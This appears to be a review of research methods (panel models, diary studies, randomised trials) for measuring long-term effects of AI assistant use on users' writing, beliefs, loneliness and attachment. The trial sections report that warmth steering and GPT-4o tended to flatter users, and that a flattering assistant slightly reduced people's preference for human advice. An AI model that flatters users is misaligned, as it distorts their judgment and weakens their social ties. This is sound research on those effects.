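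Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the flaw can produce effects that don't exist, give them the wrong sign, or make the wrong variable look like the main cause. Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, first gives each person a stable level on each variable:

$$y_{it} = \mu_t + A_i + y^*_{it}, \qquad x_{it} = \nu_t + B_i + x^*_{it}$$

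It then applies the lagged equations only to the departures from those levels:

$$y^*_{it} = \alpha\, y^*_{i,t-1} + \beta\, x^*_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

with a matching equation for $x^*_{it}$. The question is now whether people who use an assistant more than they usually do go on to score higher than they usually do. Ines was 2 below her own level in January and Tom was 2 above his, so their return to normal no longer counts as an effect of the assistant. As *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains, the separate levels also adjust for stable differences that nobody measured.

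The new model needs at least three waves. Two waves of two variables provide 10 variances and covariances, too few to estimate the model's 13 unknowns. Three waves provide 21 for 20 unknowns, which is barely enough, but *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites work showing that estimates from small samples can be unstable with fewer than four waves.

The correction can remove an apparent effect. In *Beyond access*, a study of older adults in China, people whose use of technology was persistently narrow tended to have persistently more symptoms of depression (correlation 0.56). But a change in a person's own use did not predict a later change in that person's symptoms (−0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

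The new model has its own weakness in studies of drift, because it removes any lasting change that came before the first wave. If two years with an assistant had already changed Ines's style, that change would be part of her stable level. The model is also designed for ups and downs around a fixed level, whereas drift may be a steady change in one direction. Some of the alternatives in *A Unified Framework of Longitudinal Models*, such as the latent curve model with structured residuals, give each person a trend as well as a stable level. No lagged model can find an effect that appears and fades between two waves.

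Folk and Dunn's results depended on which outcome they measured. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness four months later, and loneliness predicted more use. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more use, but use no longer predicted lower connection. Folk told 404 Media (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*) that the effects were small and that other changes in people's lives could explain both.

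### Diversity of messages after model updates

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used chat records to look for homogenization of users' ideas. They suspected a feedback loop in which companies train models on what people write, the models repeat popular ideas to users, and the users' messages shape the next model. If so, the ideas in users' messages should become less diverse, and this loss of diversity should speed up when a new version of the model is released.

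Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that mostly seemed to come from automated programs. They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts and arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

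To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If the whole tree has $|T|$ concepts and that branch has $|T_{uv}|$, diversity is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\big[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where $E$ is the average over pairs. A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair met on a branch of 1,000, the score would be 0.5.

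The researchers then used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden bend in a trend. In simplified form,

$$D_t = c + \beta t + \kappa \max(0,\, t - t_0) + e_t$$

where $t_0$ is the date the website switched to a new version and $\kappa$ is the change in slope. If diversity was falling by 0.001 a month before the switch and by 0.003 a month after it, $\kappa$ is −0.002. Most other influences, such as users' growing experience, change gradually and should not bend the line on that particular day.

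On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. At the later GPT-3.5 switch, however, only two of the six measures bent downward significantly, and one bent upward (p = 0.06). Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose significantly among messages to GPT-3.5 on three of the six measures, including the main one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have been finding more uses for the models.

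A change in who was using the site could also explain the drops. If half the users asked about religious ethics and half about tax policy, and the tax group began leaving for another service after an update, the messages would become more alike even though nobody wrote differently. People could also choose between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so a difference between the two trends may reflect who used each model and what they asked it.

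Qiu and colleagues tried to rule this out by following the most active 1% of users, about 1,700 people, and controlling for each user's identity. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the drop was significant on only two, and the main measure just missed significance (p = 0.07). Controlling for identity helps separate changes within users from changes in who the users are. But this test measures the range of ideas each person raises, not how much people resemble one another. If one user began writing only about tax and another only about religion, each would cover a narrower range of ideas, but the two would become less alike. A better check would keep the same users before and after each switch, weight them equally, and measure the diversity between them.

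Even that check would cover only messages to a chatbot, not beliefs or unaided writing. The researchers call their evidence early-stage. It is a good reason to look for bends at future updates, but it only weakly supports the claim that ChatGPT made its users' ideas converge.

### Why heavy use is not a dose

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined platform records with a randomised trial and so showed what the records alone would have missed. The researchers began with people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. Each day they added the 1,000 heaviest users to a group of "power users", who stayed in it for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

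Researchers used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Power users' conversations contained more of these cues, but a small minority of people accounted for most of the cues. The researchers then followed about 6,000 power users over three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with a given cue. The lines were flat or falling for most people and rising for a small group.

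These slopes are difficult to interpret. People entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so some would have returned to calmer use regardless of ChatGPT's effect on them. Some lines fitted to as few as 14 days will also rise or fall steeply by chance. Phang and colleagues point out that they knew too little about the users to separate the model's influence from the effects of events in their lives.

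The researchers recruited 2,539 people, 981 of whom completed the trial. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, practical or free choice), for a total of nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

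In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but the people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In Phang and colleagues' analysis, the heaviest users socialised less by the end and had become more dependent.

Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and their reasons may also have affected the outcome, so a link between minutes of use and harm doesn't show that use caused the harm. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on any of 100 people. Twenty of them have a bad month, perhaps after a breakup, and their loneliness rises by 0.5 on a four-point scale. They talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day, while the other 80, whose loneliness stays the same, talk to it for 6. A line fitted to these figures rises by 0.036 points of loneliness for each extra daily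 minute (0.5 / 14), but cutting everyone's use would help nobody. Fixed effects would not solve this, because the breakup happened during the study.

The same problem affects analyses that adjust for use. Phang and colleagues reported that people assigned to a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, after controlling for time spent. But the assignment may itself have affected how much time people spent. The engaging voice with free choice of topic was the most common condition among the top tenth of users by time spent. Among people who talked for 20 minutes a day, those assigned to text may have been more in need of company than those assigned to an engaging voice, so the comparison is no longer randomized.

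Researchers can treat use as a dose only if they assign it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and the longer break slightly reduced loneliness. Heavy use may well do some harm, but researchers could not have established this from minutes of use that participants chose themselves.

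A later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), evidently reports another outcome from the same trial. Its last study also has 981 participants, 28 days of five-minute daily conversations and the same three kinds of topic, and the paper shares two authors with the original work, so reviewers should count the two reports as one trial. The study found that people's preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Finding no significant effect on loneliness or dependence therefore does not rule out an effect on something else.

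### What a panel can support alone

A panel can show how much people change over a year of ordinary use, who changes most, and whether changes in use come before or after changes in style or belief. It can also provide evidence against large drift. If regular users' unaided writing hardly changes in a year, an assistant could be having a large effect only if something else were cancelling it out or the change had happened before the first wave.

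To attribute a change to the assistant, researchers still need a comparable group of non-users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) built one by matching. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to start using an AI companion, grouped people with similar likelihoods, and compared how the language of users and non-users changed. Users' language became more readable and more emotional, and expressed more grief and loneliness. But matching can account only for what the data contain. If someone had been bereaved but hadn't yet mentioned it, the loss could lead them both to write about grief and to seek out an AI companion.

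Researchers can make such a comparison more convincing by recruiting people before they start using an assistant and measuring them at least twice before then, to check that future users were not already changing faster than others. They can also repeat the analysis with a false start date, or on issues that the assistant never discussed. To study homogenization, they must measure how much the same people differ from one another at each wave, because those who drop out may have been the most unusual writers.

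The 2026 panels with three or more waves do not yet fill this gap. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness and social connection. Zhang tracked students' trust in AI, concerns about it and dependence on it, but had no comparison group of students who did not use it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-centred use of generative AI and later academic functioning*, adjusted for students' starting scores, but that alone does not solve the problem that Ines and Tom illustrate. None of these panels focused on unaided writing or on opinions about public issues. Adding a 250-word writing task and a few opinion questions to an existing panel would be a cheap way to start.

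## Diary studies: many short measurements per person

Diary studies usually take measurements a day or less apart, so they can show whether a fall in someone's confidence in their own writing was steady, happened in one bad week or followed a change in how the person used an assistant. A panel with a wave every four months might show only that their confidence fell between April and August. Health researchers have run hundreds of diary studies, so most of the guidance comes from studies of exercise, drinking and mood.

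### When to ask, and how often

The simplest format is an end-of-day diary. *Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Methods in Health Research* (Courtney and Dunton, 2026), a tutorial for newcomers, recommends it for things that vary from day to day, such as hours of assistant use. Its weakness is that people report from memory, so the most intense or most recent experience can colour the whole report. One infuriating answer at 5 p.m. may lower the rating of an otherwise good day.

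Prompts at random moments rely less on memory, and participants can't prepare for them. Courtney and Dunton suggest 2 to 16 prompts a day for one or two weeks, or two to four days if the prompts come every hour. A question should cover no more time than has passed since the last prompt, or people may report the same event twice.

Participants can also make an entry each time they use the assistant. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), people logged every use of an AI model for four days, making six quick selections and answering three follow-up questions each time. People make such entries while their memory is fresh, but the entries leave out the rest of the day. If people report stress while using an assistant, they may have been just as stressed all afternoon, and the study would need some prompts at random times to detect that.

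The most useful format for detecting slow change is a burst of daily measurement repeated every few months. *The Effects of Stress on Cognitive Aging, Physiology and Emotion (ESCAPE) Project* describes four 14-day bursts over three years, with up to five prompts a day, or up to 280 per person. In *Daily and Half-yearly Associations between Boundary Diffusion and Parent-adolescent Relationship Quality*, teenagers with divorced parents kept a 14-day diary five times, six months apart.

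The following schedules are reasonable starting points to test in a pilot with assistant users.

| Format | How often | Questions each time | How long | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-day diary | Every evening | 10–15 | 2–4 weeks | Details of the day |
| Random prompts | 4–6 times a day | 3–6 | 1–2 weeks | Busy moments |
| Prompts after use | After each session, up to a daily limit | 3–6 | 1–2 weeks | Unreported sessions and all time without the assistant |
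| Bursts | Any of the above | As above | 1–2 weeks, every 3–6 months | Whole bursts, as people drop out |

People skip some prompts in every diary study. According to *Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of 633 studies with a median length of 14 days, participants answered 81.4% of prompts on average, and somewhat more when an event triggered the prompt. People may answer a smaller share when prompts are frequent. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people received about 11.5 prompts a day for nine days and answered 63.4% of them.

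The effect of each extra prompt on the response rate is less clear. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) compared 488 studies and found lower response rates in those with more prompts and more days. But *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* lists several experiments that varied the number of questionnaires, in most cases between 1 and 12 a day, and found no difference. The experiments are better evidence, because studies with many prompts may also differ from the others in pay and participants. An extra prompt can be worthwhile even if it lowers the response rate. For people with severe mental disorders, *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method* estimates that going from seven prompts a day to eight lowers the rate by about one percentage point but raises completed entries from 5.48 to 6.18 a day.

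The effect of study length on response rates is also uncertain. Several meta-analyses found that longer studies did not have lower response rates, but *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* cites pooled data from ten short studies in which the rate fell from 83% on the first day to 73% on the fifth.

Which diary entries are missing can matter more than how many. If people skip the diary on hectic days, and those are also the days they use an assistant most, the diary will understate their use and perhaps its effects. Usage logs can reveal this pattern because they also cover the days without entries.

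### A bad day or a trend

Suppose Ines rates her confidence in writing alone from 0 to 100 in the evening, and her ratings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. If researchers compare one evening in January with one in June, this variation alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 10 × √2 ≈ 14 points, so a fall of 12 points would be unremarkable. If they instead ask for ratings on 14 consecutive days in each month and she completes 11, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/11) ≈ 4.3 points. A few bad evenings would then be unlikely to explain a 12-point fall, although a bad fortnight still could.

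Daily variation can be much larger than slow change. In *Eudaemonic Well-Being in Midlife Women*, participants' feelings of autonomy, competence and closeness to others varied a lot from day to day, but their weekly averages hardly changed from one week-long burst of diary entries to the next. Participants completed 85% of the possible bursts.

A diary can also help establish the order of events. If Ines is less confident on evenings after heavy use, the assistant may have lowered her confidence, or she may have woken up unsure of herself and turned to it for help. Researchers can ask her to rate her confidence in the morning and evening, and can log her use in between. They can then check whether heavier use predicts lower evening confidence on days that started with the same rating.

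A deadline could still cause both the heavy use and the low confidence. Researchers can address this with a within-person encouragement design, in which they encourage each participant to use the assistant on some randomly chosen days and not on others. *Intensive Longitudinal Methods in Work and Organizational Psychology* (Sonnentag, Neumer and colleagues, 2026) reviews this design among other methods.

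### A slope for each person

With enough entries, researchers can estimate a separate course for everyone. The usual tool is a mixed model, which combines a group average with each person's departure from it:

$$y_{it} = (\beta_0 + u_{0i}) + (\beta_1 + u_{1i})\,t + e_{it}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the average starting level and $\beta_1$ is the average slope, or change per unit of time. Person $i$'s starting level differs from the average by $u_{0i}$, and their slope differs from the average slope by $u_{1i}$. The noise is $e_{it}$.

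The table shows the weekly average confidence of two invented users, Leila and Marc.

| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average | Slope per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 56 | 55 | 50 | 46 | 43 | 50 | −3.5 |
| Marc | 44 | 45 | 50 | 54 | 57 | 50 | +3.5 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Leila's slope is the sum of her scores, each multiplied by its week's distance from the middle week, divided by the sum of the squared distances: (−112 − 55 + 0 + 46 + 86) / 10 = −3.5. A model with personal starting levels but one shared slope would fit a flat line at 50 for both people, and their changes would count as noise. With personal slopes, Leila's line starts at 57 and falls, and Marc's starts at 43 and rises.

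Five noisy scores can slope by chance, so the mixed model pulls each person's slope towards the group average. In a simple case, the share of a person's departure from that average that remains is

$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/S}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of people's true slopes, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a weekly score, and $S$ is the sum of squared distances, which is 10 here. If $\tau$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is 5, then $\lambda$ is 4 / (4 + 2.5) = 0.62, and the model estimates Leila's slope as −2.2.

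For a steady slope, lengthening the diary raises $\lambda$ more than adding entries each week. Doubling the number of weekly entries would at best halve $\sigma^2$ and raise $\lambda$ to 0.76, while doubling the study to ten weeks would raise $S$ to 82.5 and $\lambda$ to 0.93.

Personal slopes also let a model represent homogenization, which a shared slope can't. But someone who starts high and falls doesn't always end up closer to someone who starts low and rises. Leila's and Marc's scores started 12 points apart, met in week 2, then crossed and finished 14 points apart.

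### Confidence within a session, companionship over a month

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of model to changes over minutes. At KAIST, a South Korean university, they had 302 people write an essay online with GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were of completing the task alone and how much they trusted GPT-4.1. Confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111, or about half a point each over an average session. The statistical model fitted significantly better when each participant could have a different slope.

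Confidence was stable for 56.6% of participants, fell by at least two points for 27.5%, and fell but recovered for 10.9%. People whose confidence fell asked for more edits than those who stayed stable, and people who recovered asked for more feedback than those who did not. A survey given only before and after the session would have classed the recovered group as unchanged. But these comparisons cover whole sessions, so they don't show whether asking for edits lowered confidence or losing confidence led people to ask for edits.

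No comparison group wrote the essay without AI, so confidence may also have fallen because the task was harder than expected or the 30 minutes were running out. The first rating was about academic writing in general and the later ones were about this essay, which could account for part of the change. Trust rose mainly among people who began with little of it, which may be partly because someone who starts at 6 out of 7 cannot rise by two points.

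*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined changes over four weeks. The researchers invited 139 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai to chat once a week with a plain chatbot and rate it on 22 measures. The users had already rated their own companions on the same measures. In the first week 110 people took part, and 84 completed the fourth. Because the sessions were weekly, the study is closer to a short panel than a diary.

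When the researchers fitted straight lines to the gap between the two sets of ratings, only 2 of the 22 slopes were significant, but 16 measures followed a significant curve. For intelligence, participants rated the new chatbot equal to their own companion in week 1, 0.81 points lower in week 2 and 0.24 points lower in week 4. Comparing only the first and last weeks would have missed most of these changes. *To advance sleep science, let's study change* calls for one more measurement than a pattern requires, so four is the minimum for testing a curve with one bend.

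Hwang and colleagues interpret the later rise as a developing relationship, and project from the curves that two to four more sessions would have closed the gap. The projection is weak, because the same curves also predict that people would soon rate the plain chatbot above their own companion. The rise could also have occurred because people who disliked the chatbot dropped out. The early fall may have another explanation, since people's first reports of their feelings and behaviour tend to be high and then fall, probably because of a response bias and not a real change (Blozis, 2024, *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data*). The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these explanations.

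### When the questions change the user

The main weakness of a diary study is that asking people about AI every day may change how they use it. Someone who has to report four hours of use three nights in a row may cut back. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* explains that repeated questions make people monitor themselves, and they may change their behaviour because they expect the next prompt. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 19.2% of participants said the ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices.

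Payment can lead participants to use AI more than they otherwise would. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 people who used LLMs for health questions over four weeks. They earned $1.50 for each entry that reported a consultation and nothing for "No consultation today", and they submitted about 23 paid entries each. Some may have consulted a chatbot just to earn the money. Paying the same for every entry is safer.

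A quota on entries causes a similar problem. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users went without LLMs for four working days. They were asked to write an entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, with at least five entries a day. The study collected 200 entries, exactly the minimum (10 × 4 × 5), so the entries can show what the urges were like but not how often people had them.

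Arslan, Reitz and colleagues randomly left questions out of a diary that more than 1,200 people kept for up to 70 days. The day a question first appeared and its place in the survey made a negligible difference to the answers, which is somewhat reassuring. But everyone kept a diary, so the study could not show whether keeping one changed their behaviour.

The most direct way to check whether keeping a diary changes people's behavior is to randomly assign some participants to be measured only at the start and end of the study. If usage logs show that daily use falls by 15 minutes in the diary group and by 3 minutes in the other group, keeping the diary has reduced use by about 12 minutes a day.

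An ordinary control group doesn't show whether answering surveys changes participants, because both groups answer them. In a five-week study by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, one group used an assigned chatbot for social and emotional conversations and the other used AI as usual, but both answered the same weekly surveys. If the surveys made everyone feel slightly more attached to AI, comparing the groups would remove that effect. If the surveys did this only to people who confided in a chatbot every day, it would look like an effect of the chatbot. Detecting this would take four groups, with each of the original two split into people who answer the weekly surveys and people who don't.

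Researchers can also ask different groups about different subjects. Van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016) planned a 12-week trial in which one group rated their mood and another rated how energetic they felt (*Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)*). In a study of assistants, one group could report their AI use and another their sleep. To reduce reactivity, researchers can measure AI use from logs, mix questions about AI with questions on other topics, and exclude the first two or three days from the analysis.

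### Blocking and restoring access

Researchers can learn more from daily measurements if they also change people's access to AI. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* does this over about two weeks. Participants answer a few questions three times a day and visit a laboratory five times for thinking tasks, while sensors record brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. The study has four phases:

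- **Normal use** provides a baseline for each person's habits, productivity, stress and fatigue.
- **Blocking that people can bypass** helps to separate habit from need. If a small obstacle stops someone, the use was probably habitual, while each bypass marks a task for which help seemed worth the effort.
- **Full blocking** shows how people think, work and feel without a chatbot.
- **A return to normal use** shows whether any changes reverse.

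The return matters because people may improve at the thinking tasks with practice. Suppose the average score is 50 during normal use, 52 during full blocking and 59 after the return. If practice adds a steady 3 points per phase, the expected score during full blocking was 56, so people did 4 points worse than they would have with a chatbot. Without the return, the rise from 50 to 52 could be mistaken for evidence that blocking did no harm.

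This reasoning assumes that practice effects are steady and that blocking has no lasting effect. A surge in use after access returns would also be hard to interpret, because it might reflect a backlog of work and not dependence. One of Oh and colleagues' participants said, "I've been putting things off". A few days without a chatbot are also unlikely to undo habits of writing or thinking that took months to form. The study is not accepting new participants, and its page reports no results.

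### When a diary is the right choice

Diary studies are the right choice for questions about mechanisms and timing, such as which uses of an assistant come before a loss of confidence, or whether people still use a phrase they picked up from the assistant after a weekend without it. *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* makes the same case for clinical trials, where measurements taken far apart cannot directly show how a treatment works.

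A diary study is a poor way to estimate how much a population's beliefs or writing change in a year. Courtney and Dunton warn that when outcomes change over months, the benefit of measuring so often may not justify the burden on researchers and participants. People willing to answer prompts for weeks may also be unusual, and answering may change them.

A study can combine the two designs by running a panel and having a randomly chosen quarter of its members keep a 14-day diary around each wave. The 25-minute battery is too long to repeat daily, but these members could write a 50-word unaided note each evening, on a new topic each time. Someone who completed 11 of the 14 days would produce 550 words. The other members would answer only at the regular waves, so comparing the two groups would show whether keeping the diary had changed people.

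## Randomised studies lasting days to months

Panels and diaries usually leave open whether an assistant caused a change, because people decide for themselves how much to use it. In a randomised long-term study, chance decides. What the study can show then depends on exactly what the researchers assign, and they have at least five options:

- Access to an assistant, or none. What does having one do to people?
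- Encouragement to use one. What happens when more people take it up?
- The assistant's behaviour. Does a warm or flattering assistant change people more than a reserved one?
- The amount of exposure. Does a month of use do more than a single session?
- Withdrawal from people who already use one. What does continued access do for them?

### Five strengths of warmth over four weeks

In the most detailed of these trials, Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of the Llama 3.1 70B model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomised how hard the model tried to build a relationship, whether the conversations were about personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Most participants (89%) finished.

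The researchers controlled the model's warmth by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than simply telling it to be friendly. They found a direction in the activations that made replies warmer, and added this "steering vector" multiplied by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1, the model's replies contained jokes, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user. At −1 they were formal and distant, and at 0 the model was unchanged.

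Steering is harder for participants to undo than a written instruction. Participants can ask a chatbot to change its manner, and if it complies, they have in effect left their randomly assigned group. The researchers simulated such requests and scored the replies on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Models with written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so flattery may account for some of the effects.

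The warm models' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, which narrowed the gap by about 7 points over 19 sessions (19 × 0.36). Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people rating the cold models more highly over time. Without a cold group, the researchers would have seen only a decline of about 3 points in the warm models' ratings.

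Testing five strengths also showed that appeal and attachment peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have understated the effect of a moderately warm model. This matters because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of 0.28.

The markers of attachment did not all change in the same direction. On a 100-point scale, people with a warm model were 6 points sadder that the week's conversations were over than people without one. Across all groups, this sadness rose by 1.9 points a week, but people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

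Most of the rise in sadness came in the fourth week, when the conversations were about to end permanently rather than pause until Monday. This in effect changed the question's meaning, so the rise is weak evidence that attachment gradually deepened. The difference between warm and cold models is more reliable because all participants faced the same ending. That difference widened by only about 0.9 points a week, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

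Kirk and colleagues also estimated two slopes for each person, one for how much they liked the model and one for their sadness at the end of the week. For 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who had a warm model than among those who had a cold one. The classification depends only on whether each slope is above or below zero, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. This difference is moderate evidence that warmth pushes some people towards the pattern, but it doesn't show that 23% of people were dependent.

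Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health after four weeks. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect.

### One session or twenty

Everyone in the main trial talked to AI for a month, so the trial cannot show by itself whether one conversation would have had the same effect. Kirk and colleagues therefore gave 1,506 other people a single session, again with a randomly chosen model and topic. About a month later, 87% of them returned for a follow-up survey. The table shows the effect of having a warm model instead of a cold one, in points out of 100.

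| | After a month of daily use | A month after one session |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek companionship from AI | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Belief that AI is conscious or has feelings | 4.9 | 0.9 |

Both effects were significant after a month of use, but neither was significant after one session. Within each column, the warm model was randomly assigned, so each figure is a fair estimate. Comparisons between columns are less reliable because participants were not randomly assigned to a study, and people who agree to 20 sessions may differ from people who agree to one.

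Timing also complicates the comparison. People in the main trial answered these questions straight after their last conversation, while those in the single-session study answered a month after their only one. The larger effects in the main trial could mean that effects build up over repeated conversations, or that the effect of any conversation fades within a month. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to 20 sessions and others to only the last of them, then question both groups that day and again a month later.

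The single-session group also gives a rough idea of how people change over an ordinary month. In the main trial, people who discussed personal matters ended in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. But compared with the single-session group, those who discussed policy were better off and those who discussed personal matters were no worse off. Personal conversations may therefore have failed to help people rather than harmed them, although this comparison is not randomised either.

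### Flattering, neutral and challenging assistants

Ibrahim and colleagues added a group with no assistant to their three-week trial of 1,364 participants in the United States. The other participants discussed personal problems in 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. GPT-4o tends to flatter users without being told to, and the researchers used a second pass to remove affirming phrases from the neutral version's replies. The neutral version was therefore more neutral than an off-the-shelf assistant.

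People with the flattering assistant had a weaker preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than from the assistant. The preference was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with other people. This effect is small. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

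The conversation topics may have made the effects larger than they would be in everyday use. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there.

Both results come from comparing the flattering assistant with the neutral one. The group with no assistant took only the first and last surveys, while the questions about social satisfaction appeared only in the weekly ones. The trial therefore cannot show whether flattery made people less satisfied than they would have been without AI, or whether the neutral assistant made them more satisfied. Sending everyone the weekly questions would have been an easy way to find out, and would have made the groups more comparable, since answering weekly surveys can itself change people.

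### When every group changes

Akbulut and colleagues compared three chatbots in a five-day trial: one with a memory, one without, and one that received a profile of the user based on a survey. Many of the users' ratings rose in all three groups. Ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, and ratings of its competence and usefulness by 0.14 each. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in how fast these ratings rose.

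More generous answering, the possibility raised earlier, is a less likely explanation for these trends because it should also have raised ratings of how appropriate the replies were, and those stayed flat. Dissatisfied people leaving cannot explain the rise, since the analysis included only people who completed all five sessions, though the 108 who started but did not finish may have felt differently. But the topic changed every day, from the foundations of a healthy relationship to appreciation and then boundaries, and later topics may lend themselves to closer conversations.

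After the five days, participants were more likely to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot (up 0.47 points) or tell it intimate things (up 0.74). For these outcomes, the study lacked a comparison group of people who never talked to the chatbot. If such a group had answered the same questions at the start and end of the week, their change would have shown how much of the rise came from answering the questions or from the week's news.

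People can't say how close they feel to a chatbot they have never used. To test whether earlier sessions increased closeness, the researchers could have had a random group start on day five, with that day's topic. If these newcomers felt as close to the chatbot as people in their fifth session, the topic or the day would explain the rise in closeness. If they felt less close, the four earlier sessions would be the likely cause.

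The trial also shows how hard it is to randomly assign a single feature on its own. In the first session, people whose chatbot would later remember them were less willing to take its advice than the control group, although it had nothing to remember yet. The memory was part of a set of instructions that also told the chatbot how to personalise its replies, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these personalisation instructions may explain the difference.

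### Access, encouragement and the choice of control

Randomly assigning access measures a broader effect, which includes everything that follows from having the tool. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, studied 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half received an app with an AI chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and the other half waited six months for it. Over those six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. It also made the women 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, although this explained little of the improvement.

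This figure is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone offered the app with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. Only 87% of the women downloaded the app. If the offer did nothing for the rest, the effect on those who did is

$$\frac{\text{difference in outcome}}{\text{difference in the share who used it}} = \frac{0.29}{0.87} = 0.33$$

People who volunteer for an app and then have to wait may be disappointed, which could make the app look better than it is. Those who receive it may also report what they think the researchers hope to hear. Angelucci and colleagues tested for such reporting by telling a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis, which did not increase the estimated effect.

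Denying people access is harder with general assistants, since many already use one and anyone can open another. Researchers can instead use an encouragement design, in which they ask a random group to use an assistant and make no request of the rest. Suppose this raises the share of regular users from 50% to 70%, and the average length of sentences people write without help by 0.4 words. If the encouragement affected sentence length only by getting people to use an assistant, and discouraged nobody from using one, the effect of use is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 words.

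That estimate applies only to the 20% whom the encouragement persuaded to use an assistant. The half who would have used one anyway may be quite different, and they are the most likely to have drifted. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the random error by five, so encouragement designs need far more participants.

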